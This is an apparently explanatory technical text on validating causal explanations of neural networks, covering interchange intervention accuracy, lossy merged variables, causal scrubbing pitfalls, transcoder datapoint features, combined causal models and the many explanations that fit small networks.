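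One candidate graph merges h₁ and h₂ into a single variable S, which holds the sum of x₁ and x₂ and determines y. To test it, a researcher copies both hidden values from a source run into a base run. For every pair of inputs, the output becomes the source's x₁ + x₂, as the graph predicts. The graph therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, but the researcher can't tell from these swaps that the network uses t.

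The merged graph is correct under the strict definition of constructive abstraction, because y equals h₁ + h₂ whatever values the two take. But it is too coarse for someone who wants to edit the network. If they set h₂ to zero on the input (2, 3, t = 5), hoping to remove x₂ and leave 2, the output is 7, because h₂ no longer cancels the 5 in h₁.

A second candidate has two variables, with h₁ carrying x₁ and h₂ carrying x₂. The table compares both graphs with the network. The base input is always (2, 3, t = 5), which normally gives 5.

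| Source input | Values copied | Network's output | Merged graph predicts | Two-variable graph predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, t = 5) | h₂ | 6 | Nothing | 6 |
| (0, 4, t = 0) | h₂ | 11 | Nothing | 6 |
| (0, 4, t = 0) | h₁ and h₂ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, the base's h₁ is 2 + 5 = 7 and the source's h₂ is 4 − 0 = 4, which add up to 11. The two-variable graph's prediction is wrong by the base's t minus the source's t, so the graph passes every test if t is constant but fails when the base and source have different values of t.

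A researcher can check for a merged variable by splitting its group and swapping the parts separately. If this produces an output of 11, which no pair of x₁ and x₂ values adds up to, the researcher knows to look for a third quantity. But splitting reveals nothing if t is the same in every test. It also takes many tests in large groups, since 20 units have about a million subsets. And if the network stores the cancelling quantities along directions that span several neurons, splitting neuron by neuron may give confusing results without identifying t.

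### Merged values that have different effects

Merging h₁ and h₂ was harmless for predicting y because y depends only on their sum. The pairs (7, −2) and (2, 3) both add up to 5, so both give y = 5. Now suppose the network has a second output z, which is 1 when h₁ is above 4 and 0 otherwise. The first pair gives z = 1 and the second gives z = 0, so setting S to 5 has no definite effect on z. A researcher who scores only y would still measure an IIA of 1.

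*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls the broken rule the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, two detailed values may share one high-level value only if they have the same effects on later variables. A variable that breaks the condition is lossy.

The standard example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets could raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on that risk. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), researchers once thought that total cholesterol was an important variable in heart disease risk, and they assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite.

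Xia and Bareinboim give a numerical version where each kind of cholesterol is either 0 or 1. A person with only LDL has a 90% chance of heart disease, and a person with only HDL has a 10% chance. Total cholesterol is 1 in both cases, so no graph that contains only the total can predict both figures. Because the two cases are equally common in their model, a study that randomly sampled people with a total of 1 would find a heart disease rate of 50%. A graph that predicted 50% would match the study but be wrong about both groups.

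"Set total cholesterol to 1" is therefore ambiguous. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to state how each high-level intervention is carried out at the lower level. If doctors only prescribe diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, the total may be a good enough variable. If they can prescribe any diet, the error may be much larger. In tests on a neural network, the choice of source inputs determines how each intervention is carried out, so a merged variable can pass with one set of sources and fail with another.

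Redrawing the arrows may not fix a graph whose variables are poorly chosen. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers a graph with only total cholesterol and heart disease, which are correlated. It argues that, for one particular set of interventions and one way of interpreting them, an arrow in either direction gives wrong predictions.

You can still use a lossy variable consistently. In what Xia and Bareinboim call a projected abstraction, setting a high-level variable means picking at random among the detailed values it covers, each with the probability it normally has given the variable's parents.

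Their main example has two insurance companies and three plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3 but only 10% of the time under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and a data scientist merges them. When the first company sells a cheap plan, it is plan 1 in 80% of cases. For the second company, the figure is 20%. The chance that a claim succeeds under a cheap plan is then:

- first company: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
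- second company: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

In the detailed model, the company affects claims only through the plan. In the merged model, the graph needs an arrow directly from the company to the claim, because the company's identity helps predict which cheap plan someone has. Xia and Bareinboim prove which extra arrows a lossy variable requires. For example, each of its parents needs an arrow to each of its children. An arrow that skips over a variable can therefore indicate that the variable has lost detail, even if the system has no separate route around it. The projected model gives correct averages, but no actual plan has a success rate of 0.74.

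Leaving out a variable that affects several others causes a similar problem. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes an invented cancer drug, given in two doses, that helps only wealthy patients. Of the people who chose to take both doses, 85.3% recovered, largely because about 94% of them were wealthy. If everyone had to take both doses, only 50% would recover. A model that merges the doses into one "treatment" variable and omits wealth matches all the probabilities in the observed data, but it predicts that 85.3% would still recover if everyone had to take both doses. Wealth corresponds to t in the small network, where t affects both h₁ and h₂.

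To check for lossy merging, a researcher can collect activations that the graph treats as the same value and swap them. The swaps should change nothing that the graph describes. Replacing (7, −2) with (2, 3) leaves y at 5 but changes z from 1 to 0, which shows that the merge lost information. The check works only if the researcher measures z and the sampled activations differ in the detail the variable lost. If nearly all the sampled people with a total of 1 had high LDL, most swaps would not reveal the loss.

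### Inputs on which the wrong explanation works

Suppose a network copies x₁ to x₃ and x₂ to x₄, then outputs x₃, so x₂ has no effect on the output. But the test data contains only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

Now consider a graph with three variables in a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃. A researcher matches Y₁ to x₂, Y₂ to x₃ and Y₃ to the output. This graph wrongly implies that the second input determines the output, but it passes every test:

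- On ordinary runs, the output equals x₂ because x₂ equals x₁.
- If the researcher sets x₃ to 1 on the input (0, 0), the network outputs 1, as the graph predicts.
- If they set x₃ to 0 on the input (1, 1), both give 0.

The graph fails on (1, 0), where it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. The two test cases don't show which input matters, and intervening on the middle variable doesn't reveal the error, because the graph is right about everything after that variable.

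One response is that the graph is a valid description of the network on those two inputs, since it makes no false predictions there. Stating the condition x₁ = x₂ alongside the graph would make its predictions correct, but the graph would still show the wrong input as the cause. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants a compact summary of behaviour on those inputs, but someone studying the mechanism to predict what the network will do on new inputs would get the wrong answer.

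The two-variable graph passes for the same reason while t is constant. The networks trained on coloured digits also passed for this reason, since hue varied with size in all the ordinary test pictures. The check is to vary what was constant and to separate quantities that always change together. Here that means running the network on (1, 0) or (0, 1). In a language task, it might mean changing the sentence template as well as the names.

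Testing on new inputs can't fully settle whether a graph is right. For any graph that passes on a finite set of inputs, some possible network behaves the same on that set but differently on the next input. For example, it could add 1 to its answer on every input outside the set. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how trained networks behave on untested inputs.

Researchers also have to decide which variations are relevant. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal when the network is used, a failure on (1, 0) shows that the graph misidentifies the cause but may have no practical consequences. Very unusual inputs can also trigger behaviour that has little to do with the calculation under study.

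### Errors that cancel in an average

Averaging can hide failures on inputs already in the test set. Suppose a researcher swaps h₂ between (2, 3, t = 5) and (0, 4, t = 0) in both directions. The network outputs 11 and −2, while the two-variable graph predicts 6 and 3. The first prediction is 5 too low and the second is 5 too high, so the average prediction and the average output are both 4.5.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a forum post, shows how a flawed graph can pass causal scrubbing, a test that replaces activations the graph treats as interchangeable and measures the average loss. The post first checks that the method works in a simple case, a program that adds four digits from left to right. Each of 24 graphs describes a different order of addition. The correct graph had a loss of 0, shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2, and graphs that got more of the order wrong generally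 had higher losses.

The post then gives two wrong graphs that pass. In the first, the input is two bits and the correct answer is 1 when they differ. The network returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. In the graph, the network returns the second bit instead. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random, and the network is still right half the time.

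In the second example, the input is a list of numbers from 0 to 9, followed by a last number that is either 1 or −1. The correct answer is the sum of the list, but the network always adds 2 to it. The graph leaves out the last number, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random:

- In a quarter of cases, a 1 becomes −1. The sum falls by 2, which cancels the network's mistake, and the error is 0.
- In another quarter, a −1 becomes 1. The sum rises by 2, and the error is 4.
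- In the remaining half, the number stays the same and the error is 2.

The average error is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, exactly what it was before the replacements.

| Example | Normal loss | Loss after replacements | Loss with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network returns the first bit | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Network returns the sum plus 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The 0.51 is probably sampling noise. The first example is less worrying because that network is no better than chance, so there is no performance for a graph to explain. The second network does much better than shuffled labels, and the wrong graph still recovers all of its performance. Both examples need a network that makes mistakes, because if the normal loss were zero on every input, no replacement could lower it to offset the damage.

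A causal scrubbing co-author replied in the comments on the post that the method computes a demanding prediction of a hypothesis, and that false hypotheses can make true predictions. On this view, a graph can be wrong despite a good score, though a bad score still counts against it. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it also means that "100% of the loss recovered" is weak support for a graph unless the researcher has ruled out cancellation.

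The simplest check is to report the loss on each input, or at least the worst cases. In the example with the sum, the individual errors after replacement range from 0 to 4, whereas the network's normal error is always 2. A stricter test would search for the permitted replacements that cause the largest errors. However, the largest error can come from one strange input, and it is a poor measure of the graph's overall quality. Interference between unrelated parts of the network may also make individual outputs vary, and a researcher who only wants to explain average performance has some reason to ignore that variation.

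Grouping the failures can be more informative than listing the worst ones. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is true or false. They tested whether one place in the network held the final answer and found an IIA of about 0.78. Swaps mostly worked between inputs where o₁ and o₂ were not both true, so the answer was the same as o₃. Most of the inputs where the alignment failed had both o₁ and o₂ true. The activations at that place therefore seemed to track o₃ rather than the final answer, which the overall score could not show.

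Looking at individual inputs doesn't help if the graph is too coarse. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a network that checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. A graph with one node for "x₀ is greater than x₁" gets a loss of 0, because the two conditions are equivalent when both numbers are positive, as they are here. The graph is correct about the result but leaves out the two divisions. To test for those, the researcher needs a graph with a node for each division.

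### A replacement layer with a different mechanism

Some graphs describe a substitute for the network. Attribution graphs, for example, describe a model in which transcoders replace the MLP blocks and reproduce their outputs from sparse features. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs by a different mechanism. He calls the note very preliminary.

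The layer in his toy model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one:

yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ)

It handles each number separately, using one neuron for positive values and another for negative values. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, and it learned almost exactly these neurons as its features.

He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data. With this input making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributed

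p × max(0, λ(p · x) − b)

where λ and b are numbers set by training. Olah calls this a datapoint feature, because it activates on p and produces p as its output. The original layer contains nothing of the kind.

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. When the input is p, p · x is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and adds 1 to each of the first three outputs. This gives the correct answer with one active feature, while the original mechanism uses three, so the sparsity penalty in training favours the datapoint feature. The ordinary features for those three numbers shifted so that they no longer activated on p.

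The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first number falls to 0.9, the real layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1. The datapoint feature's activation is now 0.9, so by itself it outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. A graph of the transcoder on p would connect each of the first three inputs to all three outputs, but in the real layer each input affects only its own output.

Olah found that datapoint features depend on both repetition in the data and pressure for sparsity. Real training text contains many repeated passages, and the model may well have memorised some of them, in which case a datapoint feature would be an accurate description. Comparing outputs on a repeated passage can't show whether the model memorised it, because the transcoder gives the right output either way.

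The mechanisms can diverge only so far, because each transcoder has to match the network's real activations after a single step. It therefore can't replace a long calculation with a completely different one. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which would probably have to be the same if their memory contents matched after every operation.

His proposed check uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. On p, the real layer's Jacobian has non-zero entries only where an input meets its own output. The transcoder's has entries for all nine combinations of the first three inputs and outputs. Olah added a penalty for the difference during training:

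‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating the full tables would take a lot of computation, but a program can estimate the difference with much less by multiplying both by random vectors. The penalty removed the datapoint feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted.

A transcoder might satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism, for instance by using features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also doesn't expect a perfect Jacobian match to be desirable in real models, because when features share neurons, part of the Jacobian reflects that overlap and isn't worth copying.

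Jacobian matching would also miss t in the small network. A replacement that adds x₁ and x₂ directly has the same output as the network on every input. It has the same Jacobian too, since y changes at a rate of 1 with x₁, 1 with x₂ and 0 with t in both, so the test would accept it. To find t, the researcher has to change h₁ or h₂ separately inside the original network.

### Ablating the parts separately

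A swap tests whether changing part of the network can control the output, but not whether the network needs that part. Parasite features, such as the apparent carry variable in Llama, can control the output even though the network doesn't seem to need them. Sutter and colleagues built a sentiment task in which the learned map made sentiment depend on whether a text was about entertainment or food, instead of on the adjectives that expressed an opinion.

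When a swap uses a direction that combines several components, the researcher can test them separately. Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the component that has no connection to the output and repeating the swap with the rest. If the effect is about the same, that is evidence against an illusion. In the three-neuron example from the subspace dispute, removing h₁ leaves only h₂, which is always 0, so the swap no longer has any effect.

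Another check is to compare a swap along one direction with a swap of the whole site. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from Makelov and colleagues' work on indirect objects. Swapping along one illusory direction in an MLP block reduced the score difference between the two names by 46.7%, while swapping the entire block increased it by 8%. The difference between the two runs contained information that would have blocked the effect, and the narrower swap left it out. *Whose Effect Is It?* also notes that swapping along one direction never moves the activations further than swapping all of them, so checking only the size of the change would miss the problem.

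But a part can be relevant even if copying it alone doesn't match the whole-site swap. In the small network, copying only h₂ from (0, 4, t = 0) raises the output from 5 to 11, while copying both hidden values lowers it to 4. The network uses h₂, but the results differ because h₁ and h₂ both contain t, and copying only one of them stops t from cancelling.

Ablating h₁ or h₂ can also reveal t. On (2, 3, t = 5), setting h₁ to zero gives −2 and setting h₂ to zero gives 7, whereas the two-variable graph predicts 3 and 2. But if t is 5 on every input, replacing h₂ with its average gives a result that again agrees with the two-variable graph, because the average contains a −5 that cancels the 5 in h₁.

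Ablating one component at a time can also miss components that back each other up, so the researcher has to ablate them together. Gemma 2 2B's 234 components make 27,261 pairs, and if a function has three copies, ablating any pair would still leave at least one copy working.

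## Refining a graph that explains only some inputs

A graph that fails some of its tests may still be right for many inputs. Suppose it has an IIA of 0.7 on a task where an irrelevant variable would score 0.5. The graph could be exactly right for 84% of inputs and wrong for the rest. If swaps succeed only when both inputs come from that 84%, then about 70% of swaps succeed (0.84 × 0.84). But the score would be the same if each swap had a 30% chance of failing, whatever the inputs. In the first case, the researcher can keep the graph for most inputs and look for what the others have in common, which isn't possible in the second case because the failures don't depend on the inputs.

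### Sorting the failures

Li and colleagues tell these cases apart by testing every pair in a sample of inputs. They first discard inputs that the network gets wrong, so that any failures come from the explanation. They then link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Because finding the largest such group would take too long, they start from each of the ten best-connected inputs and add one input at a time, always choosing the one that keeps the group most densely linked.

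The researcher then compares this group with the inputs outside it. It also helps to sort the failures by variable and by how the output differed from the prediction.

| Pattern in the failures | Change to try |
|---|---|
| Swaps work within two groups of inputs but not between them | Split the variable |
| Most failures involve what feeds one variable | Add an arrow to that variable |
| The error follows a quantity outside the graph | Add a variable for that quantity |
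| Failures occur on a recognisable kind of input, and nobody has a better graph for it | Limit the graph's scope |

In Li and colleagues' logic task, "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", the graph with only the final answer failed mostly when o₁ and o₂ were both true, so the researchers added a variable o₄ for "o₁ and o₂". This variable matched one place in the network almost perfectly and an earlier place only partly. The failures at the earlier place depended on o₁, so the researchers split o₄ into o₁ and o₂. They recovered the whole formula starting from only the final answer, though they already knew which formula to expect.

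Sorting by variable is how Redwood Research found the missing arrows in the standard account of induction heads. In that account, a head's query comes only from the current token, its key only from an earlier head that copies the previous token, and its value only from the token it attends to. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* gives the share of the heads' contribution that survived when the researchers tested each part separately and then all three together:

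| Version of the graph | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds arrows from the other first-layer heads, with their attention averaged | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Makes no claim about how four first-layer heads work | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Claims that, for queries, three of those heads act as if they read only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

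The query was the weakest part of the standard account and improved the most. The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91% because the last version makes more specific claims and still recovers most of the performance.

The direction of an error can reveal a missing variable. In the small network where t cancels out, the two-variable graph's error was exactly the value of t in the base input minus its value in the source input. A researcher who plotted the errors against each input would see that pattern quickly.

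The simplest change is to limit the graph's scope, but a high score on a selected group of inputs can be misleading. Li and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B retrieves the language spoken in a city. Their learned subspace had an IIA of only 14.3%, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect on the network's output would also pass. A group's score is informative only if the variable takes different values across the group's inputs.

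### Combining causal models

A researcher with several partly successful graphs can also use a different one for each group of inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) developed a method for this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it did without errors. For each layer, they used DAS to test graphs whose single internal variable held either one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the full sum.

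The graphs with a single number did well up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the graph for the full sum still did well, with scores changing gradually in between. Among the graphs for two-number sums, the one that adds the first two numbers did best, probably because GPT-2 can only attend to earlier tokens. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that these middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. Intermediate scores would also appear if a layer represented one quantity imprecisely for every input.

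Their *combine* operation starts with graphs that have the same inputs and outputs but different internal variables. It divides the inputs into groups Δ₁, …, Δₖ, one for each graph. A variable V from graph j then follows the rule

V = its usual value in graph j, if the input is in Δⱼ
V = ∅, otherwise

where ∅ is a null value that marks the variable as inactive. The output follows the rule of whichever graph is active.

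In the paper's example, the network adds three numbers. If the first number is at most 3, the network starts by adding the first two. If it is between 4 and 6, the network starts by adding the last two, and if it is above 6, the network adds all three at once. On the input (2, 5, 8), the variable for the sum of the first two numbers is 7, the other variables are ∅, and the output is 7 + 8 = 15. On (5, 2, 8), the variable for the sum of the last two numbers is 10, and the output is 5 + 10 = 15.

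One of the graphs is the trivial model, which goes straight from the inputs to the answer. Its only "internal" variable is the answer, so it doesn't specify any intermediate steps. Inputs that no other graph explains are assigned to this model.

Pîslar and colleagues measure faithfulness as IIA. They define strength as the share of inputs that get a graph with some internal structure:

strength = 1 − (inputs given to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

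Faithfulness and strength trade off against each other. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of 0. Using one detailed graph for all inputs raises the strength to 1 but usually lowers faithfulness.

The researcher chooses a faithfulness threshold λ, and a greedy algorithm then assigns the inputs:

1. For each graph, give every pair of inputs a score of 1 if swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if they succeed in one, and 0 if they fail in both.
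2. Rank the inputs by how well they connect to the others.
3. Go down the ranking and add inputs to a group, leaving out any that would pull the average pair score below λ.
4. Compare the groups for all the graphs and give the largest one to its graph.
5. Remove those inputs and repeat until no graph can take any more. The rest go to the trivial model.

The average pair score is the group's IIA. Each graph keeps the alignment map that DAS learned for it beforehand.

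### What the combined models explained

Pîslar and colleagues applied the algorithm to layer 7 of the addition network, which has 1,000 possible inputs, with thresholds of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. At 0.9 and above, combined models covered more inputs than any of their component graphs, and combining all the graphs gave the best coverage. At 0.8, the difference disappeared.

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 small again learned to answer without errors. One set of graphs evaluates the brackets first, while the other uses De Morgan's laws, which turn this example into "X or not Y". At layer 10 and a threshold of 1, no single graph covered more than half of the inputs. Combining a graph that stores X with one that stores X after its own "not" (if it has one) covered 75%, and another pair covered 88%. At a threshold of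 0.8, every graph covered all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing.

The 75% is weaker evidence than it looks. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping X among those inputs should change nothing. A subspace that the network ignores would therefore pass every test on them. In 16 of the remaining inputs, X has the same value after its own operation, and a second ignored subspace would pass on those. Together they would cover 48 inputs, or 75%. Two ignored subspaces couldn't reach 88%, so the second pair is better evidence that the network uses these variables. This problem affects the addition task less, because only a tenth of its inputs have any given first number.

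### An invented example

Suppose there are 100 inputs and two graphs. At a threshold of 0.9, graph A explains 60 inputs and graph B explains 50, including 20 that graph A also explains. Together they explain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 inputs, leaving 10 unexplained.

The algorithm first gives graph A its 60 inputs. Graph B gets the 30 inputs that suit B but not A, provided they still meet the threshold without the inputs that suit both graphs. The last 10 go to the trivial model. The combined model has a strength of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for A alone and 0.50 for B alone.

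A stricter threshold lowers the coverage. A's 60 inputs form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs, and a threshold of 0.9 allows the equivalent of 177 complete failures. Suppose that all the failures involve the same 15 inputs. The other 45 then agree perfectly, and only they can stay in the group when the threshold is 1. With similar losses for B, the invented results might look like this:

| Threshold | A suits | B suits | Both suit | Covered | Unexplained |
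|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 15 | 75 | 25 |
| 1.00 | 45 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 |

A researcher should therefore report coverage at several thresholds, because "90% explained" and "65% explained" can describe the same network and the same graphs.

The scores also leave out every swap between the two groups. At the 0.9 threshold, there are 60 × 30 = 1,800 pairs with one input in each group, compared with 2,205 pairs within the groups. The combined model makes no usable prediction for the mixed pairs, because copying A's variable from an input in B's group copies a null value.

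### Mixing graphs instead of switching between them

A network may use several mechanisms at once, and their importance may depend on the input. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found this in *Mixing Mechanisms* when language models read a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then answered who loves pie. The usual graph has one variable for the position of the right pair in the list. With lists of 20 groups in Gemma 2 2B, swaps confirmed this graph at the start and end of the list, but the graph predicted only about 20% of the answers in the middle.

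Many of the wrong answers came from groups close to the predicted position, so the variable seemed to be imprecise rather than irrelevant. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added two more variables, one for the word in the question and one that points directly to the answer. They designed swaps for which each variable predicts a different answer:

- The base list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves.
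- In the source list, the second pair is "Ann loves pie", and the question is what Ann loves.
- After the swap, the position variable predicts "jam", the second item in the base list. The question-word variable predicts "ale", which Ann loves there. The pointer predicts "pie".

Their combined model gives each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_word × [i = i_W] + w_ptr × [i = i_A]

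Here i_P, i_W and i_A are the groups selected by the position, question-word and pointer variables. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, and its width σ depends on the position, so the model can be less precise in the middle of the list. The weight for each of the other two variables also depends on the group it selects.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted these numbers on 70% of 8,000 combinations of the three positions and kept 15% for the final test. They scored agreement with Gemma's answer probabilities from 0 to 1. The combined model averaged 0.95, while the position-only graph scored 0.44, worse than the 0.5 from giving every group the same probability. Replacing the bell curve with a single exact position lowered the combined model's score to 0.85, so much of the improvement came from letting the position be imprecise.

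### Can a graph that changes with the input fit anything?

Dividing the inputs into enough groups can remove every pair that would contradict a graph. If every input has its own graph, each group contains one input and there are no pairs left to test. Pîslar and colleagues also choose groups using the same swaps they then score, so every group they accept meets the threshold by construction. They don't report results on held-out inputs.

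A stricter test needs a rule that assigns new inputs to graphs before anyone runs the swaps. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to do this. In a task like the one with Pete and Ann, they used lists of ten groups, and only 24% of all input pairs had a link. A classifier given only the position in question learned to keep the first three groups and the last one. The new inputs it selected had an IIA of 90%, and 81% of their pairs had a link. A classifier based on sparse features raised these figures to 98% and 97%, but its rule is harder to understand. If a rule comes from studying earlier failures, as it did here, the researcher has to test it on fresh inputs.

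Limiting the number of graphs also makes it harder to fit noise. The combined model of Gur-Arieh and colleagues has three mechanisms and only 44 fitted numbers for lists of 20 groups, so it can't memorise thousands of distributions. But there is no agreed limit, and a limit set after seeing the results gives little protection.

Held-out inputs usually resemble the ones used for fitting. The test of the combined model used new combinations of positions in the same sentence templates. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to another task, the three mechanisms at first behaved much as before, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. A rule fitted to short lists could therefore give the wrong weights for long ones.

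Even a rule that works on new inputs doesn't prove that the network switches mechanisms. Makou and colleagues found different circuits for common and rare tokens, but this apparent specialisation came from the search. Repeated searches on the same kind of token also gave different circuits, and in models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

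Other tasks do seem to need more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive versions of the same sentences. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. When only one circuit works on both variants, its mechanism may include the other variant's, or the two mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap.

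Rai and colleagues also showed that a single circuit can score well even when it combines several mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box, and the circuit for those questions scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, and almost all of its connections came from the two separate circuits.

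Before using separate graphs, a researcher should therefore test each one on every group of inputs. To check that such tests can detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In the six models where ablations had confirmed that the two rules used separate components, the circuits differed in both connections and behaviour.

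## Choosing among several graphs that pass

Several graphs can pass the same tests on the same network, even when every variable must consist of whole neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is using networks so small that they could check every candidate.

### Every explanation of a small network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match.

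In one search, Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running every subgraph with the rest of the network removed and keeping those that made no errors. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted each neuron's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

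In the other search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and tried to match the intermediate values of each to sets of neurons. After dropping any mapping that a broader one already covered, they found 159 with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

They then repeated the searches on many networks of different sizes, each trained on one logic gate. The table gives the median number of explanations.

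| Neurons per hidden layer | Starting from circuits | Starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The figures exclude networks for which a search found nothing. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

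Networks had fewer explanations as the number of gates they learned at once rose from one to four, but adding more gates made no significant difference. The researchers had expected the decrease, because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each one. Language models have far more tasks than these networks but also far more neurons, so we can't tell from this result whether they should have more explanations or fewer.

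The toy setting probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Two binary inputs allow only four cases, so there are few chances to rule out an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last three layers of connections separately and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each also works when joined to all the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many. But this network is still tiny, and the task is easy.

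Many of the explanations also differ very little. The paper lists 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. In some of them, a neuron computes "P or Q", and in others it copies P, where P means "not both inputs are 1" and Q means "neither input is 1". P is true whenever Q is, so the two labels agree on every input. If interpretations that agree on all four inputs count as one, the 24 reduce to six.

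Those six differ in how they divide a neuron's activations into two values. Each first-layer neuron has one activation level when neither input is 1, another when one input is, and a third when both are. A true-or-false variable has to merge two of these levels, but a three-valued variable could keep all three separate.

The algorithms in that network were similar too. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings. Two are the same formula with its variables negated, and the other two add a redundant step. Location was more ambiguous, since either of two neurons could represent "a or b".

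### Two algorithms for XOR

A single swap can distinguish two XOR algorithms if the researcher knows which neurons hold the intermediate values. Take these two:

Algorithm 1: u = a OR b,  v = a AND b,  output = u AND NOT v
Algorithm 2: u = a AND NOT b,  v = b AND NOT a,  output = u OR v

Suppose the base input is (1, 0) and the researcher copies u from the source input (0, 1).

- In algorithm 1, u is 1 in the source and v is 0 in the base. The output is 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1.
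- In algorithm 2, u is 0 in the source and v is 0 in the base. The output is 0 OR 0, which is 0.

Copying u makes the algorithms give different results on only six of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

The ambiguity returns when the researcher also has to find u. Consider a network with two hidden layers:

p = a OR b,  q = a AND b,  s = a
r₁ = p AND NOT q AND s,  r₂ = p AND NOT q AND NOT s
output = r₁ OR r₂

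On ordinary inputs, r₁ equals "a AND NOT b" and r₂ equals "b AND NOT a". If the researcher looks for algorithm 1 in the first layer, copying p from (0, 1) into (1, 0) leaves the output at 1, as predicted. If they look for algorithm 2 in the second layer, copying r₁ between the same two inputs changes the output to 0, also as predicted. Both algorithms have an IIA of 1 across all possible swaps.

These two explanations don't contradict each other, although Méloux and colleagues would count them as incompatible because they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour. A larger graph with all five hidden values predicts every result, and marginalising some of its variables gives either algorithm. Two graphs conflict about the network only if they predict different outputs for the same change to the same activations. One run of the network with that change can then show that at least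 one of the graphs is wrong. This test works only if the alignment map is restricted, because an unrestricted map can make any graph fit.

### Are circuits in language models unique?

Researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons in a language model, though not every circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for groups of 12 neurons (4,096 subsets per group). In one example, Yavuz asked a model who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and Simba is the intermediate step. Yavuz copied the neurons' activations from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is.

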